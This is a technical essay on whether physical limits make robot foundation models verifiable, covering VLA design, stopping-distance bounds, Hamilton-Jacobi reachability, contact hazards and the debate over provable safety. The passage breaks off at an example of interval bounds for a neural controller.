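# Does Physical Grounding Make Robot Foundation Models Easier or Harder to Verify?

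## Robot foundation models and the claim that physics makes them checkable

A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data and then use to control robots across many tasks. Someone asks the robot in ordinary language to tidy a kitchen or unload a truck, and the network turns that request and the camera images into movements. For decades, engineers instead wrote separate programs for perception, planning and control, and each robot did one narrow job. Most robots still work this way. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of single-purpose industrial robots in use at around 5 million. But investment has shifted toward general-purpose robots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute, puts the money companies have raised for them at over $18.7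 billion and dedicated funding for their safety at roughly zero.

Some argue that verifying a robot foundation model before it works near people should be easier than verifying a chatbot. They reason that a robot can only move, and that its motors, speed and surroundings obey known physics, while a chatbot can produce any text. Critics reply that the problem is still open-ended because the model's behavior also depends on camera images, language and the situation.

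### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions. Its core is usually a vision-language model, a network trained on internet data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. An image encoder cuts each camera picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). The instruction also becomes a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot's readings of its own joints as short lists of positions, velocities and forces, which are turned into vectors too. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then combines all of these vectors, so the word "peeler" can change how the network represents the patches that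 show a peeler.

Robot foundation models produce movements in one of two ways. The older method treats a movement as a kind of word. Developers divide the range of each motor command into bins and assign each bin a token, which is an entry in the network's vocabulary. If a command covers 10 centimetres and has 256 bins, the finest step is about 0.4 millimetres. Developers often reuse the entries that the network used least, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. They then train the network on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control until it produces the right action tokens. Google's RT-2 (2023) used this method. So did OpenVLA (2024), which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and is built on the language model Llama 2, according to *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim,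 Chen and colleagues, 2026).

The newer method keeps the vision-language model and adds a second, smaller network that generates continuous movements. The π series from the company Physical Intelligence is the best-known example, and Xu and colleagues see the field shifting this way because continuous output gives smoother motion. In π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues introduced in April 2026, the smaller network is an "action expert" with 860 million parameters. It uses a technique called flow matching to turn random noise into a plausible sequence of movements in five steps. Each sequence, or chunk, contains 50 target positions. A simple controller then drives the joints towards each target. The further a joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes, with some damping.

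Two details of this design matter for checking it. The expert starts from noise, so the same pictures and instruction can produce different movements each time. Most of the robots run at 50 targets per second but carry out 15 or 25 targets before the next chunk takes over, so a movement can be based on pictures half a second old, or somewhat older once computing time is added.

π0.7 is also not really one network. Its prompt can contain the task, the current subtask, the desired speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, which the developers always set to 5 when the robot is working. A second model of the same design can write the subtasks. A third, which Ai and colleagues built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, can draw pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds from now, and the action model then tries to bring that scene about. With everything switched on, a verifier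 has three networks to account for, and the largest of them is the one that draws.

### Current models and their sizes

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, 4 billion of them in the vision-language model. It was still the newest named model on Physical Intelligence's release list in late October 2026. Smaller ones exist: NEO-VLA, from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia, has a core of 2 billion parameters and feeds pixels to it without a separate image encoder, according to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026). Larger ones exist too. In October 2026 a startup released a robot model with 50 billion parameters, as reported by Koetsier (2026), in *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence*. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control an entire humanoid, came out in July without a published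 parameter count in the announcement by Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

Experiments with one model, NEO-VLA, on one benchmark suggest that a robot model's open-ended language ability contributes to its motor control. If so, developers could not make the model easier to verify by removing that ability once the robot had learned to move, at least not without hurting its performance. After fine-tuning on robot actions alone, NEO-VLA lost its ability to understand text and succeeded in only 10.7% of attempts on a simulated test with randomised scenes. When the fine-tuning also included data on understanding images and text, success rose to 69.4%, DoNews reported.

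Not every robot foundation model is a VLA any more. NVIDIA's GR00T 2, announced in November 2026, is a "world action model", a single network that predicts future camera images and the robot's actions together (易, 2026, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*). NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* calls the video model at the core of such systems a "physics prior", a term that is easy to confuse with physical grounding, the fact on which the hopeful argument rests. A network that has learned how scenes usually unfold may well move more sensibly, but its predictions are still the output of a trained network and can still be wrong. Physical grounding means that a model's inputs come from physical sensors and its outputs act only through a body with fixed limits, which is true however well or badly the network is trained.

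General-purpose models have also started to run robots directly. In mid-2026 the Physical AI Safety Institute wrote that developers avoided this because the results were poor. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on the robot benchmark RoboLab-120. However, by 易's figures, it needed 18.56 seconds for each decision, against about 0.12 seconds for the fast version of GR00T 2. At that speed a general model can plan but cannot react in time to catch a falling cup. Developers therefore usually have a slow reasoning model send instructions to a fast one, an arrangement that both Gemini Robotics 2 and GR00T 2 support.

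### What it would mean to verify one

Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a stated set, whereas testing tries only a sample of inputs. The requirement, called the specification, states precisely what the system must do or must never do. For example, "the gripper never moves faster than 25 centimetres per second while a person is within one metre" is a specification, but "the robot is safe" is too vague to be one.

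Stating such things mathematically requires a state, which is the list of numbers, such as positions and velocities, that describes the robot and its surroundings in a mathematical model. One of the robots that run π0.7 has two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, so its state has 14 positions and 14 velocities, or 28 numbers. A loose object adds 12 more for its position, its orientation and how fast both are changing.

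The robot and its surroundings form a closed loop in which the controller acts, the world changes, and the controller acts again on what it then senses. A small error in one movement changes the next image, which changes the next movement. So a wrong output may do no harm if the robot corrects itself in time, and a series of outputs that each look reasonable may still end in a collision. Verification therefore has to cover the whole loop rather than the network's outputs for single images.

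Evidence about a loop comes in three grades, and much confusion about "verified" robots comes from mixing them up.

The strongest form of verification is a proof over all inputs, which shows that the robot never breaks the specification from any starting state in a stated set, under any disturbance in a stated range. Even this proof is about a mathematical model of the robot, the camera and the room. If the real gripper has more play in its joints than the model allows, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer applies to the robot.

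A weaker, probabilistic guarantee bounds how often the robot fails, with a stated confidence and under a stated distribution of conditions. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this chance drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts. This holds only if the trials are independent draws from the conditions the robot will meet at work, which is hard to ensure in a setting such as a kitchen.

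Test results are the weakest grade, because they cover only the cases that someone tried. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that GR00T 2 succeeded on average in 95% of attempts across 50 tasks after five demonstrations of each. That figure is useful to a buyer, but NVIDIA chose the tasks, and the figure puts no bound on what the robot does in any other task.

### Four premises

Much of the appeal of the argument that physics makes robot foundation models checkable comes from factory robotics, where engineers have decades of experience with requirements such as "do not hit anyone who enters the work area". The argument extends to a network with billions of parameters only if four premises hold.

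1. Every output passes through actuators with fixed limits. The network may demand any speed it likes, but the motor has a maximum, and the electronics cut off whatever lies beyond it. However strange the network's behaviour, the commands that reach the world lie inside a box whose sides an engineer can look up.

2. The resulting motion follows known equations in few variables. Given the current state and the motor commands, mechanics determines the next state, up to disturbances such as friction or a nudge. Those equations do not change when developers retrain the network.

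3. One can write harm as a set of physical states. "Gripper within 5 centimetres of a face and moving at more than 10 centimetres per second" picks out a region in the space of all states. Safety then means staying out of that region.

4. The physical state and a few further conditions, such as lighting and camera position, fix what the robot perceives. The camera does not receive arbitrary pictures. It receives pictures of this table, with the arm here and the cup there, under this lamp.

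The argument depends on the fourth premise more than it may seem to. π0.7 takes up to four camera views at 448 by 448 pixels, with three colour values per pixel. That is about 2.4 million numbers at each moment, and nobody can cover every combination of them. But nearly all of those combinations are coloured static that no camera will ever record. If 28 numbers describe the robot, 12 a cup, and five the light and the camera mounting, then every picture that can occur depends on 45 numbers.

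Put together, the premises turn the closed loop into one formula. Write *x* for the state, *e* for the lighting and similar conditions, *ℓ* for the instruction and *w* for disturbances. The camera is a function *h*, the network is a function *π*, the motor limits are a function *clip*, and mechanics is a function *f*. Then

next state = *f*( *x*, clip( *π*( *h*(*x*, *e*), *ℓ* ) ), *w* )

Premise 4 supplies *h*, premise 1 the clipping, premise 2 *f*, and premise 3 the set of states that the loop must never enter. For a given instruction, verification means checking whether any permitted starting point, described by a few dozen numbers with known ranges, leads into that forbidden set within, say, ten minutes. The problem is finite-dimensional and bounded in this sense. The billions of parameters remain, but they belong to a function whose inputs and effects are both limited.

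A bounded set of states can still be hard to check. Ten values for each of 45 numbers already give 10⁴⁵ combinations. π0.7 can also use up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart, so the state has to include the last several seconds. The state must also include the model's random noise, which adds some hundreds of numbers, unless the developers fix the noise in advance. If anything makes the check feasible, it is continuity. When an arm moves through free space, a slightly different starting position usually leads to a slightly different path. A single calculation can then cover a neighbourhood of states, and a finite number of neighbourhoods can cover the box.

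A chatbot has no counterpart to this, because its prompts have no useful geometry. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, so checking one prompt does not show how the chatbot will respond to similar ones. The number of possible prompts is finite but vast, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens. No equation predicts what a reader will do with the answer, and its effects have no physical limit like the one a motor places on a robot. Whether a paragraph of chemistry is harmful also depends on who asked for it. Chatbots are easier to test in one respect: their developers can replay real conversations exactly, while a robot's developers must rely on a simulator or a laboratory.

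No premise in the argument constrains the instruction *ℓ* in the formula. The instruction is not part of the physical state, and neither mechanics nor motor limits restrict what someone may ask. The argument therefore covers only one instruction or a fixed list of them, but people buy robot foundation models because they want to go beyond a fixed list. When a reasoning model directs the robot model, the instructions come from another neural network.

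### The opposing view

Kim and colleagues at Texas A&M, Purdue, Amazon and NVIDIA argue that physical constraints cover only part of safety for these robots. They divide safety into three kinds. Action safety means that the robot avoids collisions, stays within its joint limits and does not press too hard. Decision safety means that the action suits the situation. An arm that puts a soft toy on a hot stove has made an unsafe decision, even if it moves slowly and gently and touches nobody. Human-centred safety means that the people around the robot find it predictable, understandable and trustworthy over a long period of working with it.

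Their argument against static verification, a check carried out once before deployment, is roughly that engineers cannot write down all the constraints in advance and leave them unchanged, as classical robot safety assumes. A robot that takes arbitrary requests in arbitrary homes meets hazards that depend on context, so the list has no natural end. Much of the risk comes from rare combinations of circumstances, which both the list and the training data tend to lack. People also adapt. Someone who has lived with a robot for six months may stand closer to it and watch it less than on the first day, so a rule that suited the first day may no longer fit.

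This argument mainly contradicts the third premise, that harm is a set of physical states. It also casts doubt on the word "few" in the fourth, since a home can contain nearly anything. Kim and colleagues support their argument with a survey of the literature, but no experiment comparing a verified robot with an unverified one. They still see a use for verification. They want separate safety modules outside the foundation model, and one of their requirements is that engineers can verify each module independently. The disagreement is over how much of the harm a robot can do is covered by properties that anyone can state in advance.

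Some AI safety researchers go further, arguing that existing methods handle action safety well, almost regardless of which model controls the robot, while decision safety is almost unguarded. The claim about decision safety is fair if it means that nothing guarantees safe decisions, but researchers have tried to prevent unsafe ones. Kim and colleagues list language models that judge plans before the robot acts and learned simulators that predict the outcome, though they consider both unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

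The first half looks too generous. Kim and colleagues themselves note that methods for enforcing physical limits need an accurate model of the robot's motion and a forbidden set defined in advance, and that both often break down outside controlled settings. Applying a physical limit can also depend on a neural network. Parada says that Gemini Robotics 2's reasoning model detects people nearby and triggers a safe stop if someone comes too close. The limit is a simple distance threshold, but the robot relies on a neural network to determine from camera images whether there is a person to measure the distance to.

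## What a robot's body and motion limit, whatever its controller does

The first two premises, that motors have fixed limits and that motion follows known equations, do not depend on the network. An engineer can therefore treat the network as unknown, assume it sends the worst commands the motors can carry out, and work out what would happen to someone nearby. This is attractive because the network has billions of parameters. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes verifying an entire foundation model as problematic, because such models are large, random and open-ended in meaning. It proposes choosing which parts of the system to verify by how tractable they are, a criterion that strongly favors the brakes.

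### A safe distance for any controller

Suppose a mobile robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. A sensor watches for people and can trigger the brakes in 0.1 seconds without going through the network. The brakes then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second.

The robot rolls 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 metres during the reaction time. Braking then takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 seconds and covers 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres, so the robot needs about 0.71 metres and 0.85 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.36 metres. If the sensor triggers the brakes when the gap shrinks to 2.07 metres, the robot has stopped by the time the two meet.

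This calculation does not involve the network, so the distance is still 2.07 metres if the network is badly trained or an attacker controls it. This holds only if the network cannot raise the top speed, blind the sensor or disable the brakes.

Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring, and they have used it around industrial robots for years. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the distance as

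*S* = *v*ₕ (*T* + *v*ᵣ/*a*) + *v*ᵣ*T* + *v*ᵣ²/(2*a*) + *C*

where *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T* is the reaction time, *a* is the braking and *C* is an allowance for errors in sensing. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. As *Safe physical HRI* (2019) explains, the specification splits the allowance into several parts, one of which is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The 1.6 metres per second is the default walking speed. The worked example sets *C* to zero, and every centimetre of sensing error would add a centimetre to the answer.

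The other inputs matter more than that.

| Change to the example | Separation needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2.07 m |
| The person runs at 3 m/s | 3.26 m |
| The reaction takes 0.6 s | 3.62 m |
| A wet floor halves the braking to 1 m/s² | 3.84 m |

If the robot foundation model itself had to signal the brakes, the reaction time would be roughly 0.6 seconds, since π0.7 can act on images that are half a second old. This delay is a good reason to give the brakes their own sensor.

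Published versions of this calculation are worth checking too. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for an arm moving at 5 metres per second, before any allowance for errors in locating the person. It assumes the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and within 5 centimetres. But steady braking from that speed in 0.1 seconds takes 25 centimetres, and using that figure would nearly double the 0.236 metres.

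Engineers can also rearrange the formula to compute how fast the robot may move at its current distance from a person. The robot in the example may move at up to 0.77 metres per second when a person is one metre away and 0.34 at half a metre. At 16 centimetres, which is how far the person walks during the reaction time, it must stop. The bound is valid, but it may leave a robot that nobody wants to buy, because the robot can never hand anyone a cup and would move very slowly for much of the day in a narrow kitchen.

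The mechanics are the same in a home as in a factory, but the safety rules differ. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates part of ISO/TS 15066, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 edition excludes consumer products for the home, service robots that deal with the public and applications on mobile platforms, which together cover most of the places where people hope to use robot foundation models.

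### Limits for robots that touch people

The second method in ISO/TS 15066, power and force limiting, permits contact if it is gentle enough. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes it as a cap on the kinetic energy that passes to the person. If a region of the body tolerates a force *F* and gives way like a spring of stiffness *k*, the robot may transfer *F*²/(2*k*). Setting this equal to the energy of the collision gives a speed limit:

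*v* = *F* / √(*μk*), with *μ* = *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ)

Here *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the effective masses of the robot and the person in the collision. As an illustration, suppose the body region tolerates 140 newtons and has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the effective masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 40 for the person. The energy limit is then 0.39 joules and the speed limit is 0.31 metres per second, and neither depends on the network.

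How much force injures a person is harder to determine than how much force a robot exerts. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which moving robot parts made contact with people and tissue samples. A person who can move away freely tolerates forces up to 20 times higher than one whose hand the robot has trapped against a table. When the part that traps someone is sharp or edged, the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage. A draft of the 2025 standard also treated any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, but Thumm and colleagues point out that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at that speed.

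SARA shield works with any controller. In every control cycle, it checks a short plan made up of one step from the controller followed by a complete braking manoeuvre. If no contact is possible during the plan, or if any possible contact would be gentle enough, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a way to stop that the shield has already checked. In experiments, the robot stayed within the contact limits and worked considerably faster than under earlier methods.

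Thumm and colleagues state the conditions their guarantee depends on. They assume that no part of a person's body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second and that people do not throw themselves at it. The person's pose must be measured with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used a motion-tracking system for this, which few kitchens have. An operator must also supply a map of every surface against which the robot could trap someone, and tell the system if an unusually large person is present.

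### Forward and backward reachable sets

SARA shield relies on a calculation that also works for much more complicated motion than a robot rolling towards a person. The forward reachable set contains all the states a system can reach from a given set of starting states. When the controller is unknown, the engineer includes every command the motors can carry out. Nobody can compute this set exactly for most systems, so engineers compute an over-approximation, which contains the true set and may be larger. Thumm and colleagues enclose each robot link and each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, large enough to contain every position it could reach within a given time. If the capsules do not overlap, contact is impossible. The robot slows down when they overlap, even though contact may still be impossible.

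Forward sets grow quickly. The person in the example could be anywhere within 1.36 metres after 0.85 seconds and anywhere within 16 metres after ten seconds, which is enough to reach any part of most homes. For an unknown controller, a forward set is therefore informative about the next second or so, but very little about the next minute. This is why SARA shield checks short plans that end in a stop.

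Backward reachability starts from the failure. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the set of states from which the system will fail even under the best control. A robot that is 0.4 metres from a wall and moving toward it at 1.5 metres per second is already inside the tube, because it needs 0.56 metres to brake.

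For every state outside the tube, some sequence of commands avoids the failure, but nothing guarantees that the network will choose it. So the tube bounds what the body can do, but it guarantees that the robot will avoid the failure only if something takes over from the network at the boundary. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) requires the system to start outside the tube and apply the best safe action whenever it reaches the boundary. Until it reaches the boundary, the network can issue any command.

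### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the standard way to compute both the tube and the best safe action. It begins with a function *l*(*x*), usually the signed distance from the state *x* to the failure set, which is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. For a robot driving toward a wall, *l* is the remaining gap *d*.

The signed distance describes only the present. The value function *V*(*x*) is the smallest signed distance that will occur from now until the end of the period under study, if the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. When it is positive, the robot can stay safe. When it is zero or negative, the robot is in the backward reachable tube. For the wall, without disturbances or reaction time, the value function has a simple form:

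*V*(*d*, *v*) = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

At a distance of one metre and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, this comes to 0.44, so full braking stops the robot with 44 centimetres to spare. At 0.4 metres and the same speed, it comes to −0.16, so even full braking stops the robot 16 centimetres too late.

Few real problems have a formula like that, so a computer works backwards in time. It starts with *V*₀ = *l* and repeats the safety Bellman equation:

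*V*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = min { *l*(*x*), maxᵤ min_w *V*ₖ( *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ) }

The margin from here on is the smaller of the margin now and the best margin still available one moment later. The function *f* is the robot's mechanics and *w* the disturbance, as before. The variable *u* replaces the network's output and ranges over every command within the motor limits. An ordinary Bellman equation, of the kind used to train game-playing programs, adds up rewards over time. The safety version takes a minimum instead, so that an hour of good driving can't offset a collision. The disturbance can also depend on the command, which *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes as an informational advantage that makes the result conservative. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, which is where the names Hamilton and Jacobi come from.

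The best safe action is the command that attains the maximum. In continuous time, it is the one that moves the state most directly towards higher values of *V*. Near the wall, an extra 0.1 metres per second reduces the margin by nearly 8 centimetres, so the best action is clearly to brake as hard as possible. For an arm with seven joints and a person leaning across it, the best action is much less obvious, but a value function supplies it for every state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that the size of the value serves as a safety margin, while the function's gradient gives the best evasive direction.

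All of this assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues point out that the classical theory no longer applies directly when the robot has to estimate its state from a camera.

### What a grid costs

Standard solvers store *V* on a grid. With 100 points per variable, an object moving in three dimensions, with three positions and three velocities, needs 100⁶ = 10¹² cells. At four bytes per cell, that takes four terabytes, which is large but feasible. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven angular velocities, so it needs 100¹⁴ = 10²⁸ cells, even without any variables for the person. A computer that updated a billion cells per second would take about 300 billion years to go through that grid once, and it would have to do so for every time step. Cutting the grid to ten points per variable still leaves 10¹⁴ cells and makes it too coarse to distinguish a near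 miss from a collision.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a 2017 tutorial on the method, called most direct applications intractable for this reason. In November 2026, *Estimation-Aware Reachability* still gave the same reason for the restriction to systems with few variables. Some problems can be split into smaller ones. If motion along each of three axes is independent of the others, three grids of 10⁴ cells can replace one of 10¹². But the joints of an arm are not independent, because swinging the shoulder changes the load on the elbow.

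The other option is to replace the grid with a neural network. DeepReach, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, trains a network to approximate the value function. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions, which would be more than enough for a seven-joint arm.

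A network that is accurate almost everywhere can still have the wrong sign at a critical state and label it safe when it is unsafe, so its accuracy is not a guarantee. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses testing to recover part of the lost guarantee. Roughly, the method samples many states that the network labels safe, simulates each one, and raises the required margin until failures are rare enough. This gives a probabilistic bound on the share of unsafe states among those that still meet the margin, which is weaker than the proof that the grid would have given. Computing reachable sets in a learned latent space weakens the guarantee further, because a network has also chosen the variables.

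Thumm and colleagues use capsules instead of a grid, because capsules take little computation even for an arm with many joints. The method is conservative, since the capsules contain a good deal of space that neither the robot nor the person will ever occupy. So far, the strongest guarantees for arms come from checking whether the arm can stop before it hurts anyone, rather than from finding the full set of safe states, which is harder.

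### Contact, cloth, knives and hot tea

Premise 1 holds up well, but Premise 2 is more doubtful because a household robot does most of its useful work by touching things.

The continuity that helps verify an arm moving in free air is lost on contact. When a gripper pushes a cup, a difference of a millimetre can decide whether the cup slides or tips over. Each point of contact may be open, sticking or sliding, and each case has different equations. A hand with ten possible contact points has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and it may pass through dozens of them while picking up a spoon. The equations also include friction, which can change when the cup is washed.

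Soft objects make verification harder. A crude model of a towel, with a 20 by 20 grid of points that each have a 3D position and velocity, has 2,400 variables, and stiffness varies from towel to towel. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes classical verification as often unsuitable when the dynamics are unknown, and surveys methods that learn from recorded behaviour instead. But data about one towel may not apply to another.

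The limit on stopping distance mostly still holds when a robot handles objects. A robot carrying a towel brakes about as well as one without it, and an engineer can allow for the heaviest permitted load. But it becomes hard to prove anything about where the objects end up.

Some objects also change how much force is harmful. A force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 1.4 megapascals when spread over a square centimetre, but 140 megapascals on a square millimetre of knife edge. SARA shield can handle sharp shapes by setting a lower energy limit for each, but only if it is given the shape. A robot that picks up whatever it finds in a drawer changes its shape several times an hour and needs a camera to detect each change, so the proof depends on the camera again.

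The energy limit does not address the danger from hot liquid. An emergency stop can even cause the accident, because a robot that brakes in time to avoid an approaching person may well splash hot tea on them. Under steady braking at 2 metres per second squared, the surface of a drink tilts by about 11.5 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, the tea rises 8 millimetres at the front edge, and sudden braking can make it slosh nearly twice as high.

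### Robots that cannot simply stop

The induction behind SARA shield needs a state that the robot can always reach and where it can safely remain. For a robot arm, Thumm and colleagues use a complete stop. This choice assumes a kind of robot that can safely stop and stay stopped, which is easy to forget in a factory, where emergency stop buttons are common.

A walking humanoid is in a controlled fall for much of each step. The simplest model of walking treats the robot as an inverted pendulum. In that model, if the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving at 1 metre per second, the robot has to place its foot about 0.3 metres ahead of that centre to come to rest. If a cat is lying there, the robot cannot stop on that step. Cutting the power would not help, because the robot would fall over. A 60-kilogram humanoid releases about 530 joules when its centre of mass falls 0.9 metres.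 Only part of this would go into a person underneath, but the energy limit in the earlier example was 0.39 joules.

Drones show the same difficulty more clearly. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 10 metres hits the ground at 14 metres per second. It can hover instead, but it needs somewhere to land before the battery runs out.

Even an arm bolted to a table can be unsafe when still. If it stops with someone's hand pinned underneath, it keeps pressing. SARA shield limits the force of the impact, but Thumm and colleagues leave the clamping that follows to an additional reaction scheme. An arm that stops while holding a pan over a lit hob is also unsafe.

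So there is no universal safe stop. Engineers can replace it with a backup manoeuvre, such as two steps and a crouch for a humanoid or a descent to a known landing spot for a drone, and prove that the robot can always complete it. In principle, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds every state from which such a manoeuvre exists, since the states outside the tube approach the largest possible safe set over a long enough horizon. But a humanoid with 30 joints has 72 variables, including the position and orientation of its body, so a grid would need 10¹⁴⁴ cells. The backup also depends on knowing where the free floor is, while the stop in the first example required only a level, dry floor.

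### Proofs about models and proofs about the world

Every guarantee described so far is a theorem about equations, and people who work on AI safety disagree about how useful such theorems are. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed controlling advanced AI by surrounding it with systems that provably meet safety requirements. Their examples included drones and DNA synthesis machines.

Critics answer that proofs apply only to a mathematical model of a drone, which leaves out physical faults such as a loose screw. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. By one estimate the critics cite, about four fifths of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from sources other than software. Companies that build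 self-driving cars have a strong incentive to sell a car that provably cannot crash, but none of them does. Even with a perfect model, engineers would have to measure the initial conditions and establish that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

Omohundro agrees with many of the details but draws a different conclusion, arguing in part that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience and that the engineering disciplines have formal models based on those laws. This seems to mean that engineers could in principle derive a robot's behaviour from first principles, but in practice they measure the grip of rubber on wet tile rather than derive it from particle physics, and the result depends on the tile. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) predicts that proof assistants, programs that check each step of a derivation, will expose loopholes and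 contradictions in physical arguments. That would make the models more reliable as mathematics, but engineers would still have to measure how slippery a particular floor is.

The other part of the reply is better. Omohundro argues that engineers can design systems so that a proof is possible, instead of having to verify whatever system they already have. In the stopping-distance example, the designers added a speed limit, a sensor and a brake, which left a proof short enough to do by hand without verifying the network.

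In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a general version of the programme. It has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, whose proof holds relative to the world model. Defenders of the programme complain that critics attack a stronger claim than anyone made. Proving that an arbitrary strand of DNA is harmless might require simulating a human body for years, but proving that a synthesiser will not make any of the pathogens on a list is a much narrower job. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) takes a similar line on formal methods in general, arguing that a proof depends on a model, on assumptions and on a match with the deployed system, and that these conditions give it meaning.

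The critics are right that no proof will bring a physical machine's failure rate to zero. For robots, though, the number of claims about the world that a proof depends on matters a great deal, as does whether anyone can check them. The 2.07 metres depend on a top speed, a braking rate, a reaction time, a walking speed and a sensor that detects people. A technician can test the brakes every morning and add a margin for wear. The wet floor in the table shows what happens when one of these claims is wrong, and that engineers can calculate in advance how wrong it may be. A proof that a humanoid will never knock over a hot pan would depend on far more claims, many of which nobody knows how to measure.

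Meanwhile, AI has made the proofs themselves much less work to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each one exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. They hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

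This hardly addresses the main objection, because the critics had already granted that AI would help with proving theorems and said the difficulty lay in modelling and specification. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has now moved to those tasks. Software is also a favourable case. Chip designers build a processor to match a written description, so a model based on that description is close to exact. A kitchen floor isn't built to match a model of friction, so we can't expect such a model to fit it as closely.

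In the stopping example, the program that reads the sensor, evaluates the formula and triggers the brakes is ordinary software, and a bug in it would make the 2.07-metre figure worthless. Proving that the program never crashes would not be enough, because it also has to brake at the right distance. That requirement is a single inequality and the program is small, so an AI system can now realistically prove that the program meets it, although a technician still has to check the brake pads.

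## Proving the behaviour of a neural network that controls a robot

A guarantee that holds for any controller can show that a robot will stop in time, but not that it will reach the sink or stay on its path, because a robot whose network sent the worst possible commands would do neither. Engineers have to include the network in the proof if they want to prove what the robot achieves, or to let it work closer to people than a worst-case distance allows.

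The easiest case is a controller that reads the robot's exact state. It takes a short list of correct positions and speeds, with no camera images, and outputs motor commands. These conditions are nearly ideal for verification, so if physics makes robot networks easy to verify, the benefit should appear here first.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to check such a controller. Sampling is a form of testing, which industry uses widely because it scales well. Certificate methods look for a mathematical function whose existence proves the system is safe, but such functions are often hard to find. Reachability analysis computes forward reachable sets, here using the commands the network gives rather than every command the motors can carry out. Most of the tools below use reachability analysis.

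### Interval bounds

These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Imagine a robot on a rail. Let *x* be its distance from a target in metres, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step, a network with two neurons moves the robot by *u*:

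*x*′ = *x* + *u*, with *u* = −0.5 ReLU(*x*) + 0.5 ReLU(−*x*)

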